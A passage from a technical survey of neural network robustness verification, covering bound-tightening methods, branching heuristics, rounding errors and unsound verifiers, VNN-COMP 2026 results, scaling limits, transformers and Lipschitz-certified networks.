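where the sums cover the neurons that the case fixes. A proof for the case with the first neuron on and the second off, for instance, gives $d_1 \le d_2$. The inequality excludes only inputs already known to be safe, and it can tighten the bounds in other parts of the search.

### Clip-and-Verify

β-CROWN can in theory update every neuron's range after each split, but this takes too long. On one network with up to 1,600 unstable neurons, a full update took about 10 seconds per case. Most implementations therefore compute the ranges once, before the first split, and keep them. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, found two faster ways to tighten them.

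Both express a split as a linear inequality in the network's inputs. If a case requires $z \le 0$ and bound propagation has shown that $z \ge g \cdot x + h$, every input in the case satisfies $g \cdot x + h \le 0$. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box of inputs to fit this inequality. For each coordinate with $g_i > 0$, the new upper limit is

$$x_i \ \le\ \frac{1}{g_i}\Big(-h - \sum_{j \ne i} \min_x g_j x_j\Big),$$

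with a matching lower limit when $g_i < 0$. In the ball around $(0.2, 0)$, the case $a \le 0$ means $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$. Since $x_1$ is at least 0.05 and $x_2$ at least −0.15, it follows that $x_1 \le 0.15$ and $x_2 \le -0.05$. The remaining square has one ninth of the original area. Within it, $b$ lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so the second neuron is on, and the bound on the margin rises from $2/3$ to the exact 0.7. On the network with 1,600 unstable neurons, recomputing the ranges from stored linear bounds over the smaller box takes 0.3 seconds instead of 10.

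Complete clipping keeps the inequality and tightens selected neurons' ranges directly. With one constraint, it finds the best value of a single multiplier. As in the β-CROWN example, the bound consists of straight pieces that meet where some coefficient becomes zero, so sorting these points gives the exact optimum. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round takes 0.0028 seconds. The solver Gurobi, when stopped after ten iterations, takes 2.47 seconds and gives about equally accurate bounds.

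Verifiers that divide the input region can use a linear lower bound on the output margin to find the part that still needs checking. In the two-neuron example at radius 0.4 around $(0,0)$, this bound is $0.2 - x_1$, which is positive wherever $x_1 < 0.2$, so three quarters of the square need no further work. In the remaining strip, $a$ and $b$ range from −0.2 to 0.8, and the new upper edges limit the rival's score to 0.96, which completes the proof without splitting a neuron.

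Complete clipping reduced the number of cases but didn't always save time. On a control benchmark, the number of cases fell from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds. On a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, the number of cases halved while the time rose from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Relaxed clipping took 1,194 seconds on the same benchmark. Complete clipping helped most on the hardest queries. It verified one drone controller in 29 hours, while the versions with relaxed clipping and with no clipping both reached the three-day limit.

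Zhou and colleagues also compared the methods on image classifiers. The table gives the percentage of queries proved, and the last column gives an upper limit for any verifier.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 71.0 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B, adversarially trained | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
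| CIFAR-10, oval22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | – | 60.5 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | – | 69.0 | 72.0 | 78.5 |

Cutting planes helped most on oval22, which has only 30 queries. On the larger CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, clipping helped more than BICCOS's cutting planes. Even the strongest combination failed to prove 13.5% of the CNN-B queries, although the upper limit does not rule out proofs for them.

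### Choosing which neuron to split

The order of splits can greatly change the size of a search. Bunel and colleagues' rule, BaBSR, uses Wong and Kolter's formula to estimate how much fixing each neuron would raise the bound, then chooses the neuron with the highest estimate. In 2021, Alessandro De Palma and colleagues introduced filtered smart branching (FSB), which takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, computes actual bounds for both halves of each split, and chooses the split with the largest improvement. On β-CROWN's base network, FSB reduced the average number of cases from 510,000 to 208,000.

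Testing one split at a time can still be misleading. In the two-neuron example, splitting on either neuron leaves the worst bound at $3\epsilon$, so a rule that scores a split by its worse half would rate both as useless. The benefit appears only after two splits. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, therefore test sequences of two splits. This takes longer, so they do it only near the start of the search, where a poor choice affects the most cases. In the verifier Marabou, they score a split by

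$$\frac{p\,q}{p + q + 1},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the numbers of other neurons that become stable in the two halves. Five in each half scores 2.3, while nine in one half and one in the other scores only 0.8. If another neuron turns out to be on in both halves, it must be on in the whole case, and Marabou can keep that fact.

On 235 queries about patterns of neuron activity, lookahead raised the number Marabou solved with BaBSR's rule from 30 to 47, but only to 36 when one depth parameter was changed from 5 to 4 or 6. On the computer-systems benchmark, lookahead raised the number solved with Marabou's own rule from 82 to 94. One hard query took 66 seconds instead of 538, but an easy one took 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2. α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on β-CROWN, already used FSB and gained less. Across six image benchmarks, lookahead let it solve two more queries and cut the average time for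 queries that needed splitting by 15% to 24%.

Verifiers can also save time by skipping cases that are unlikely to lead to a proof. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, examined α,β-CROWN's searches on five networks and found that a split lowered the bound in at most 3.4% of steps. Because bounds rarely fall along a path of splits, the cases the verifier fails to prove mostly come before those it can prove. Their verifier, BMiner, fixes increasingly large groups of neurons until it reaches a case it can prove, then uses binary search to find the earliest provable case on that path. Over 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 queries, this reduced average times by 17% to 30%.

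The conflict learning method of Elsaleh and colleagues reuses results from earlier queries. When Marabou proves that a combination of neuron states contains no counterexample, it records the combination as a conflict, which remains valid at every smaller radius. In the two-neuron example, a query at radius 0.6 finds a counterexample, but it may first rule out the case with both neurons off. Later queries at smaller radii can then skip that case. A SAT solver, a program for true-or-false constraints, checks each new case against the stored conflicts and can also deduce the states of other neurons.

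In a search for the robustness radius of MNIST images, conflict learning reduced the average time per image from 316 to 234 seconds. Marabou recorded about 107 conflicts per image but used them only about 8 times to remove a case or fix a neuron. On a spacecraft-control task that repeatedly divided the input region, conflict learning reduced the time from 84 to 44 seconds. Each piece of a region can reuse all the conflicts found for the whole region.

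### What a timeout leaves

When a search runs out of time, the largest radius already proved remains a valid lower bound on $r_0$. Suppose a verifier proves the two-neuron example robust at radius 0.3, then runs out of time at radius 0.4 after splitting only on $a$. The bound on the margin at 0.4 is still −0.2, so the certified radius stays at 0.3.

Other methods bound the distance directly, without testing chosen radii. A mixed-integer solver that minimises the distance to a misclassified input keeps a running lower bound on that distance, which it can report whenever it stops. GeoCert explores the network's linear regions outward from the original input, in order of increasing distance. If it stops early, the distance it has covered without finding a misclassification is a certified radius. According to *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, GeoCert gives a stronger lower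 bound than direct mixed-integer search when time is limited. The same paper introduces LayerCert, which extends this outward search by using the way each layer subdivides the previous layer's regions.

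## Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

A certified radius is proved for a network that computes with exact real numbers. In practice, both the network and the verifier round their results after almost every operation. Verifiers are also large programs, and several have contained bugs. A verifier can therefore issue a false certificate even when its method is sound in theory.

### The order of additions

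Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits. The order of additions doesn't matter for real numbers, but it can change a floating-point sum. Suppose a computer keeps three decimal digits, and add two hidden neurons to the two-neuron example that always output 100. The margin adds one and subtracts the other:

$$m(x) = 100 + 1 - \max(0,a) - \max(0,b) - 100.$$

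The two new terms cancel, so $r_0$ is still $1/2$. At the input $(0.45, 0.15)$, $a$ is 0.6, $b$ is 0.3 and the exact margin is 0.1.

| Order of additions | Running total | Computed margin |
|---|---|---|
| $100 + 1 - 0.6 - 0.3 - 100$ | 101, 100, 99.7, −0.3 | −0.3 |
| $100 - 100 + 1 - 0.6 - 0.3$ | 0, 1, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.1 |

A proof of robustness at radius 0.45 is correct for the real-number network but false for a program that uses the first order. Replacing 100 with 16,777,216 causes the same problem in single precision, a common 32-bit format, where the first order then gives −1.

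The software and hardware that run a network determine this order. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, compared five ways the PyTorch library can compute a convolutional layer on CPUs and GPUs. Most had visibly different rounding errors. The Winograd algorithm, which saves time by rearranging the multiplications, had larger errors than the others.

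### Interval coefficients

DeepZ and DeepPoly guard against rounding by replacing each coefficient with an interval that contains the exact value. They round the lower end down and the upper end up. With three digits, a slope of $2/3$ becomes the interval from 0.666 to 0.667. DeepZ's expression for the output of an unstable ReLU becomes

$$\hat y = [\lambda^-, \lambda^+]\,\hat x + [\mu^-, \mu^+] + [\mu^-, \mu^+]\,e_{\text{new}},$$

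where the intervals contain $\lambda = u/(u-l)$ and $\mu = -ul/(2(u-l))$. In the first order of additions above, outward rounding gives totals of 101, then 100 to 101, 99.7 to 101, and −0.3 to 1. The lower end is negative, so there is no proof. The network may also add its terms in a different order from the verifier, and Singh and colleagues add error terms to the intervals to allow for this.

DeepPoly needs one more rule, because its backward substitution depends on the sign of each coefficient. When a coefficient is an interval with both negative and positive values, such as −0.001 to 0.002, Singh and colleagues stop substituting for that variable and use its numerical range. If the variable lies between 0 and 5, the term is at least −0.005.

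The safeguard doubles the storage for coefficients, at least doubles the arithmetic, and makes the bounds slightly looser. Even so, DeepZ was no less precise than Fast-Lin when Singh and colleagues compared them. They point out that neither Fast-Lin nor Reluplex accounts for rounding, so the two verifiers' proofs are not guaranteed to hold for floating-point networks.

According to Jia and Rinard, the safeguard covers layers that compute each weighted sum directly. Using Winograd convolution or lower-precision hardware would either invalidate the guarantee or require a different analysis.

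### Wrongly certified images and networks

Jia and Rinard searched for false certificates from MIPVerify, which relies on a floating-point solver. They used adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and looked for images whose smallest margin was barely positive.

1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify can only just prove it robust. Making it darker by a further factor of about $10^{-7}$ must cause the proof to fail.
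2. Use MIPVerify to find the point in the ball where the margin is almost at its minimum.
3. Change small patches of that image at random by up to $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per pixel, without leaving the ball, and keep each change that lowers the margin computed by the running network.

They tried this on 32 images from each dataset with all five implementations, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 cases, they found an input that the running network misclassified even though MIPVerify had certified the ball. Winograd convolution accounted for 32 of the 82. In 18 cases, the image from step 2 was already misclassified, so the third step was unnecessary.

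These images were chosen to lie at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so the success rate is weak evidence of what would happen on ordinary test images. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Its bounds are too loose to prove a near-zero margin, which gives it some accidental protection.

That protection disappears if an attacker can design the network. Jia and Rinard built one in which the correct class has the constant score $10^{-7}$ and the rival class's score is the output of a single ReLU. They set the ReLU's bias so that its input is exactly zero at the worst point of the ball. In exact arithmetic the rival's score is zero throughout the ball, and CROWN certified the network. In all five implementations, rounding errors raised the rival's score above $10^{-7}$ at some input in the ball. Multiplying both scores by $10^7$ at the end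 makes them look normal. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) also uses rounding errors to construct networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes.

A network can even be designed so that rounding changes its prediction. In three-digit arithmetic, a neuron that computes $100 + 0.4 - 100$ outputs 0 if the terms are added from left to right, but 0.4 if the large terms cancel first. A designer could connect this neuron to the scores so that the classes swap only on hardware that adds the terms in a particular order. A verifier that accounts for its own rounding errors but not the network's would not detect this.

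Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because nothing limits the error to such a small amount, especially in a network that an attacker has designed. Solving the mixed-integer program with exact fractions would probably be too slow, and the result would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic.

One suggestion is to restrict the network so that every activation is a multiple of $s_0$ and every weight is a multiple of $s_1$. Every exact weighted sum is then a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. If the rounding error is at most $E$ and $s_0 s_1 > 2E$, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic then also applies to the program, but researchers have studied how to train and verify such networks much less than ordinary ones.

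Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that the usual file formats for networks leave out most details of the final program, including its number types and numerical optimisations. It tests general software verifiers on floating-point network code. These verifiers can in principle cover every rounding step, but they don't scale well to large networks, and some users have gone back to real-number models or plain testing. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies rounding errors in certificates based on Lipschitz bounds.

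### Planted counterexamples

Programming errors in a verifier are hard to notice when no other tool can confirm or refute its proofs. This happened in 2023 at VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Marabou reported proofs for every query in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no participant found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

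Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore built queries with known counterexamples for *SoundnessBench*. They chose a random point near the edge of the perturbation ball around each input and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin. Adversarial training on the same balls removed other counterexamples that an attack could easily find. They kept only the planted points that neither AutoAttack nor a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each found. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary.

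The benchmark has 26 small networks and 206 planted counterexamples, mixed with ordinary queries so that developers can't assume every query is false. If a verifier claims to have proved any of the 206, it has made an error. The table shows the number of false proofs, with α,β-CROWN and the verifier NeuralSAT both set to split neurons.

| Networks | Planted counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou, 2023 version |
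|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional with average pooling | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Convolutional with tanh | 18 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformers | 20 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| All others | 148 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both use the auto_LiRPA library. An average pooling layer slides a window across the image and outputs the mean of each window. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, and it gave wrong bounds without a warning when windows overlapped or left gaps. Its developers have since fixed the error. Two verifiers that agree are therefore weak evidence if they share code. Marabou's developers suspected its connection to Gurobi's quadratic solver, but the exact cause remained unknown.

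The last row contains no false proofs, which is encouraging for plain ReLU networks. But each run was limited to 100 seconds, and a query on which the verifier times out can't reveal an error.

VNN-COMP now includes its own version of SoundnessBench. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every query in that year's version had a counterexample. Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, tests for errors in both directions. It encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas as networks with one hidden layer, so the correct answers are known in advance.

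### Settling disagreements between verifiers

The correct answer to most competition queries is unknown. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers place the burden of proof on the tool that reports a counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, any tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points, whereas a correct answer earns 10.

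Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small fixed tolerance, but this changes the query. In the two-neuron example at radius 0.49998, the smallest margin is 0.00004, so a proof of robustness is correct. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, the point $(0.50005, 0)$ would count as a counterexample, since its margin is −0.0001. The proof would be correct for the original query and the counterexample for the relaxed one, although the two answers contradict each other.

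In 2026 the organisers ran each submitted input through the network with a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime and applied these rules.

| Input constraints | Output constraints | Points | Can refute another tool's proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met exactly | Met exactly | 10 | yes |
| Met exactly | Met only within $10^{-4}$ | 10 | no |
| Met exactly | Missed by more than $10^{-4}$ | −150 | no |
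| Not met exactly | Any | −150 | no |

The point $(0.50005, 0)$ now fails because it lies outside the ball. The point $(0.49998, 0)$ has a margin of 0.00004, so it gets the full score as a counterexample but can't refute the correct proof. The second row is there because a verifier may find a real counterexample whose margin is slightly positive in the organisers' run.

The rule still allows two contradictory answers to earn points. The reference run also rounds, so it may disagree with the real-number network that most verifiers analyse. If it added the terms of the three-digit example in the first order, it would compute a margin of −0.3 instead of the true 0.1, and the organisers would penalise a correct proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that using a fixed software version makes such results repeatable but doesn't determine whether a borderline counterexample is valid on every system.

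On the 2026 competition's main set of 3,373 queries, the organisers recorded one incorrect result each for α,β-CROWN and CORA, 58 for nnenum, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate. These counts include missing counterexamples, so they aren't counts of false proofs. Agate's developer reported a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. Five of the 13 tools had no recorded errors, which means only that nobody refuted their proofs. The five include Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

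### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but accepting a claim that none exists normally requires trusting the whole verifier, which is too complex to verify directly. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes an alternative in which the verifier outputs a proof and a much simpler program checks it, so only the checker has to be reliable.

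*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) stores the proof as a tree that follows the verifier's splits. The checker works as follows.

1. Confirm that the root of the tree matches the original query.
2. Visit the cases one by one, updating the equations and ranges after each split.
3. Check that every range the verifier tightened follows from one of a few permitted rules.
4. At the end of each branch, confirm that the listed multipliers combine the constraints into a contradiction.

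In the two-neuron example at radius 0.4, a counterexample in the branch with both neurons on must satisfy $a + b \ge 1$. Multiplying the limit $x_1 \le 0.4$ by 2 gives $a + b = 2x_1 \le 0.8$, a contradiction. The checker never has to divide, which makes its arithmetic more stable. If a branch fails the check, the user receives a warning. The original claim may still be true, and another solver that produces proofs can supply a replacement proof for that branch.

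Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers, so it can make rounding errors too. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presents a checker written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The new checker is slower than the C++ one but calculates with unlimited precision. Imandra's prover can also verify the checker's code, although that work was unfinished in 2023.

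Proofs can also become extremely large. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) remove facts that the verifier derived but the proof does not require. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the verification time, not counting the time spent producing the proof.

A checked proof rules out errors in the verifier's reasoning about the query, but it doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network. Each proof-producing system also works only with the verifier it was built for. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

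## How large a network can be certified

In 2026, the best verifiers proved robustness for an image classifier with 138 million weights, but they ran out of time on many queries about vision transformers with only about 70,000. The number of weights is therefore a poor predictor of whether a proof will succeed. The number of unstable neurons and the set of inputs the proof has to cover matter more.

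### Time and memory

The table gives approximate computing requirements for a fully connected network with $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, excluding storage for the weights.

| Method | Multiplications | Numbers stored for one layer |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary run | $mn^2$ | $n$ |
| Boxes | $2mn^2$ | $2n$ |
| Zonotopes, most neurons unstable | order of $m^2n^3$ | up to $mn^2$ |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | order of $m^2n^3$ | up to $n^2$ |
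| Best single-neuron relaxation | two linear programs per neuron | the constraints of all earlier layers |
| Branch and bound | cost of one bound × number of cases | one set of bounds per open case |

An ordinary run of a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons takes $10^7$ multiplications, while CROWN takes about $10^{11}$. Doubling the depth multiplies CROWN's total by four, and doubling the width multiplies it by eight. With 100,000 neurons per layer, CROWN takes $10^{17}$ multiplications, or nearly three hours on a GPU that does $10^{13}$ per second. Convolutional layers need far fewer because each neuron depends on only a small part of the previous layer.

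Memory can run out before time does. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, describe how a verifier stores a zonotope, as a centre and a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per noise variable. Every unstable ReLU adds a column. Suppose that each layer has 100,000 neurons, the input is a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values, and each coefficient takes four bytes. If a share $q$ of the neurons is unstable, the matrix after $k$ layers takes

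$$4 \times 100{,}000 \times (3{,}072 + 100{,}000\,kq)\ \text{bytes}.$$

| Unstable neurons | After one layer | After five layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 GB | 3.2 GB |
| 10% | 5.2 GB | 21 GB |
| All | 41 GB | 201 GB |

A box for the same layer takes 0.8 megabytes. The GPU that most tools used at VNN-COMP 2026 has 24 gigabytes, so the zonotope with 10% unstable neurons would barely fit after five layers, with no room to compute the next one. Storing its coefficients as intervals to guard against rounding errors would double its size. The zonotope estimate assumes that every coefficient is stored, including zeros. A new noise variable affects only its own neuron at first and spreads gradually in a convolutional network, so a verifier that skips zeros needs less memory.

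CROWN can save memory by bounding a few neurons at a time, but standard implementations of box propagation, CROWN and α-CROWN keep all their weight and coefficient matrices on one GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two techniques for training large models to divide these matrices among several GPUs. This raises the memory limit but does not tighten the bounds.

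### Radius, depth and splitting

A larger radius makes more neurons unstable. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, a first-layer neuron whose input is $c$ at the centre of the ball becomes unstable when $\epsilon\,\|w\|_1$ exceeds $|c|$, where $w$ is its row of weights. If it has $d$ weights of size $1/\sqrt{d}$, a common scale at the start of training, then $\|w\|_1 = \sqrt{d}$, so the range of its input also widens with the number of pixels. If the values of $c$ are spread evenly between −2 and 2, the shares of unstable neurons are as follows.

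| Image | Input values | Unstable at 1/255 | Unstable at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 5% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 11% | 22% |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 76% | 100% |

These figures are for a fully connected first layer. A convolutional filter covers only a few pixels, so neurons in a convolutional first layer have narrower ranges, but the ranges widen in later layers.

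With the same weights, errors can grow quickly with depth. A layer with $n$ inputs multiplies the half-width of a box by $\sqrt{n}$, and a ReLU whose input range is centred on zero halves it. With 1,024 neurons per layer, the net factor is 16 per layer, or 4,096 over three layers. Linear bounds grow more slowly because they account for terms that cancel, but Fast-Lin's certified radius at four layers was still only about a quarter of its radius at two.

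Splitting can tighten loose bounds enough only if few neurons need to be split. On the small CIFAR-10 network where β-CROWN examined 510,000 cases per query, it processed about 2,300 cases per second. At that rate, it could check every on-off pattern of 17 neurons in 100 seconds, and a GPU ten times as fast would raise this to only 21 neurons. Real searches settle most patterns in large groups, but the hardness theorems make it unlikely that any method can always avoid exponential growth in the number of cases.

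### VNN-COMP 2026

The 2026 competition is the most recent comparison of verifiers on equal terms. Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on 24 main benchmarks. Each team chose from a few cloud machines of equal cost, and ten chose one with 32 virtual processors and an A10G GPU. For most benchmarks, the time limits of all queries totaled at most six hours.

α,β-CROWN placed first with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279. PyRAT, which came third with 1,814, uses abstract interpretation with several kinds of zonotopes and is thus the closest of the three to AI2. The next table shows the results on five image benchmarks. In each cell, the first number counts proofs and the second counts counterexamples.

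| Benchmark | Queries | Time per query | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 s | 127 + 33 | 125 + 33 | 88 + 31 | 104 + 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 100 s | 139 + 38 | 139 + 39 | 75 + 35 | 100 + 36 |
| VGG-16 | 18 | 20 min on average | 18 + 0 | 16 + 0 | 15 + 0 | 15 + 0 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 100 s | 123 + 0 | 111 + 0 | 70 + 0 | 63 + 0 |
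| Certified training | 60 | 6 min on average | 27 + 11 | 22 + 11 | 6 + 10 | 16 + 4 |

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers are residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights. α,β-CROWN failed to settle 209 of the 3,373 queries in the main set, and 162 of these came from the image benchmarks in the table.

Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits a neuron. It proved 544 queries, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, but none were from these five benchmarks. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers, this is partly because the proposers had removed the queries that simple linear bounds could prove. SuperSimple also ran without a GPU.

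The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, but this result needs caution. Nobody refuted any of the proofs, but the benchmark's proposers had removed almost every query with a known counterexample, so false proofs would be hard to expose, as Marabou's were in 2023. The organisers recorded ten incorrect results for ACT on other benchmarks.

The certified-training benchmark uses six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP at radii of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on TinyImageNet. Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, and those queries used almost 35 days of computing. The benchmark includes 18 of them.

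Widening the standard CIFAR-10 network raised the share of undecided images from 6.6% to 14.3% at radius 2/255. The wider network has a lower certified accuracy, 60.3% against 66.0%, but if every undecided image were robust, its accuracy would be higher, 74.6% against 72.6%, so it is unclear which network is more robust. At 8/255, verification timed out on only 1.3% of the images for either network, probably because training at a larger radius leaves fewer unstable neurons.

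### Changes since 2025

Four of the image benchmarks also appeared in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, with the same number of queries. The table compares the number of proofs.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN, 2025 | α,β-CROWN, 2026 | PyRAT, 2025 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 127 | 61 | 88 |
| TinyImageNet | 137 | 139 | 68 | 75 |
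| VGG-16 | 17 | 18 | 13 | 15 |
| Vision transformers | 125 | 123 | 83 | 70 |

Only the gain on CIFAR-100 is large. The queries also changed between the two years, so differences of one or two proofs mean little. For example, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 VGG-16 queries in both years, but one had a counterexample in 2025 and none did in 2026. PyRAT ran without a GPU in 2025 and with one in 2026, which may explain part of its improvement.

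The table leaves out NNV, which reported 190 proofs for CIFAR-100 in 2025. The organisers counted 19 of these as errors when they accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. NNV also has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Large networks and small regions

VGG-16 is the largest ReLU network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN settled every query on it. The queries allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, so settling them all does not show that the network is robust to large changes across the whole image.

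| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| MetaRoom | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
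| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

Dividing the input region works well even for a network with 67 million weights when there are only two inputs. The MetaRoom networks, which recognise indoor objects, have thousands of inputs, but the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by only about 0.00025 degrees.

The Relusplitter benchmark separates the effect of unstable neurons from that of the function a network computes. Its networks are rewritten so that some stable neurons become unstable while the output stays the same for every input. This makes a property harder to prove without changing whether it holds. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled all 120 of the benchmark's queries and PyRAT settled 94.

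At the other extreme, a proof may have to cover every possible input. Athavale and colleagues propose a version of global robustness that requires any two nearby inputs to receive the same class if the network classifies both with high confidence. Their verifier, TwoSafe, follows two inputs through the network at once and uses an additional zonotope to bound the difference between them. The previous best method could handle 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe handles a layer of 500, or six layers of 50, with up to 561 input features. These networks are much smaller than VGG-16, but the proofs cover far more inputs.

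### Transformers and language models

Transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks because their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose that $x$ and $y$ each range from $-s$ to $s$. Their product is $-s^2$ at both $(s,-s)$ and $(-s,s)$, and $(0,0)$ lies halfway between those points, so every convex enclosure of the product must include $-s^2$ at $(0,0)$, where the true value is 0. This error quadruples when the ranges double, whereas the error of a relaxed ReLU only doubles. Attention also uses softmax, which adds exponentials and a division.

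The competition's vision transformers are therefore small. They have two or three layers and three attention heads, classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and replace the usual layer normalisation with a simpler operation. The radius is 1/255.

For text, the competition's safeNLP benchmark tests whether a classifier recognises a user asking if they are talking to a machine, or asking for medical advice. A language model turns each sentence and its rephrasings into vectors, which are reduced to 30 numbers each, and the verifier examines a box around these vectors. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 queries, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. However, the classifier has only 128 hidden neurons, and the proofs do not cover the language model that produces the vectors. A counterexample may also be a vector that no real sentence produces.

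*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies zonotopes to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights and 12 layers. The aim is to prove that the most likely next token, a word or part of a word, stays the same when the input changes within a given radius. The method approximates the network by its gradient at the original input and encloses the error. Computing gradients for all 50,257 tokens would take too long, so it computes them for only some and uses a Lipschitz bound for the rest. The test covered 50 inputs at each radius. Such proofs cover small changes to the vectors that represent the text, and replacing a word usually changes those vectors much more.

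*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead proves properties of small circuits within a transformer. At the scale of GPT-2, it verifies only the closing of quotation marks on a declared set of prompts, and a counterexample exists outside that set. The proof covers a specially constructed component rather than GPT-2's original mechanism. None of these results comes close to a guarantee about everything a language model might output.

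### Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing

Two other approaches certify much larger networks. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes both as the current leading methods for $\ell_2$ changes, ahead of relaxation methods.

The first approach limits how fast a network's outputs can change by design. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews the theory. If the whole vector of scores changes by at most $K$ times the $\ell_2$ size of an input change, the difference between two scores changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,K$ times that size. An image with the margin $m(x)$ therefore has the certified radius

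$$\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,K}.$$

In the two-neuron example, $K$ is 2 and the formula gives 0.354, less than the exact 0.5, because it allows the correct class's score to change too, although that score is constant. On ordinary deep networks, the product of the layers' norms makes $K$ far too large. A Lipschitz network avoids this by keeping the norm of every layer at 1 or below during training. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that the certificate then takes only one run of the network.

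The largest networks with deterministic certificates are of this type. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained ImageNet classifiers with one to two billion weights, about ten times as many as VGG-16. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 1, these classifiers improved certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. LipNeXt uses neither ReLUs nor convolutions. Its layers rotate or shift the data without stretching it, and its nonlinearity is a variant of the absolute value. The method therefore can't certify an existing ReLU network, and a new network would have to be trained to replace it.

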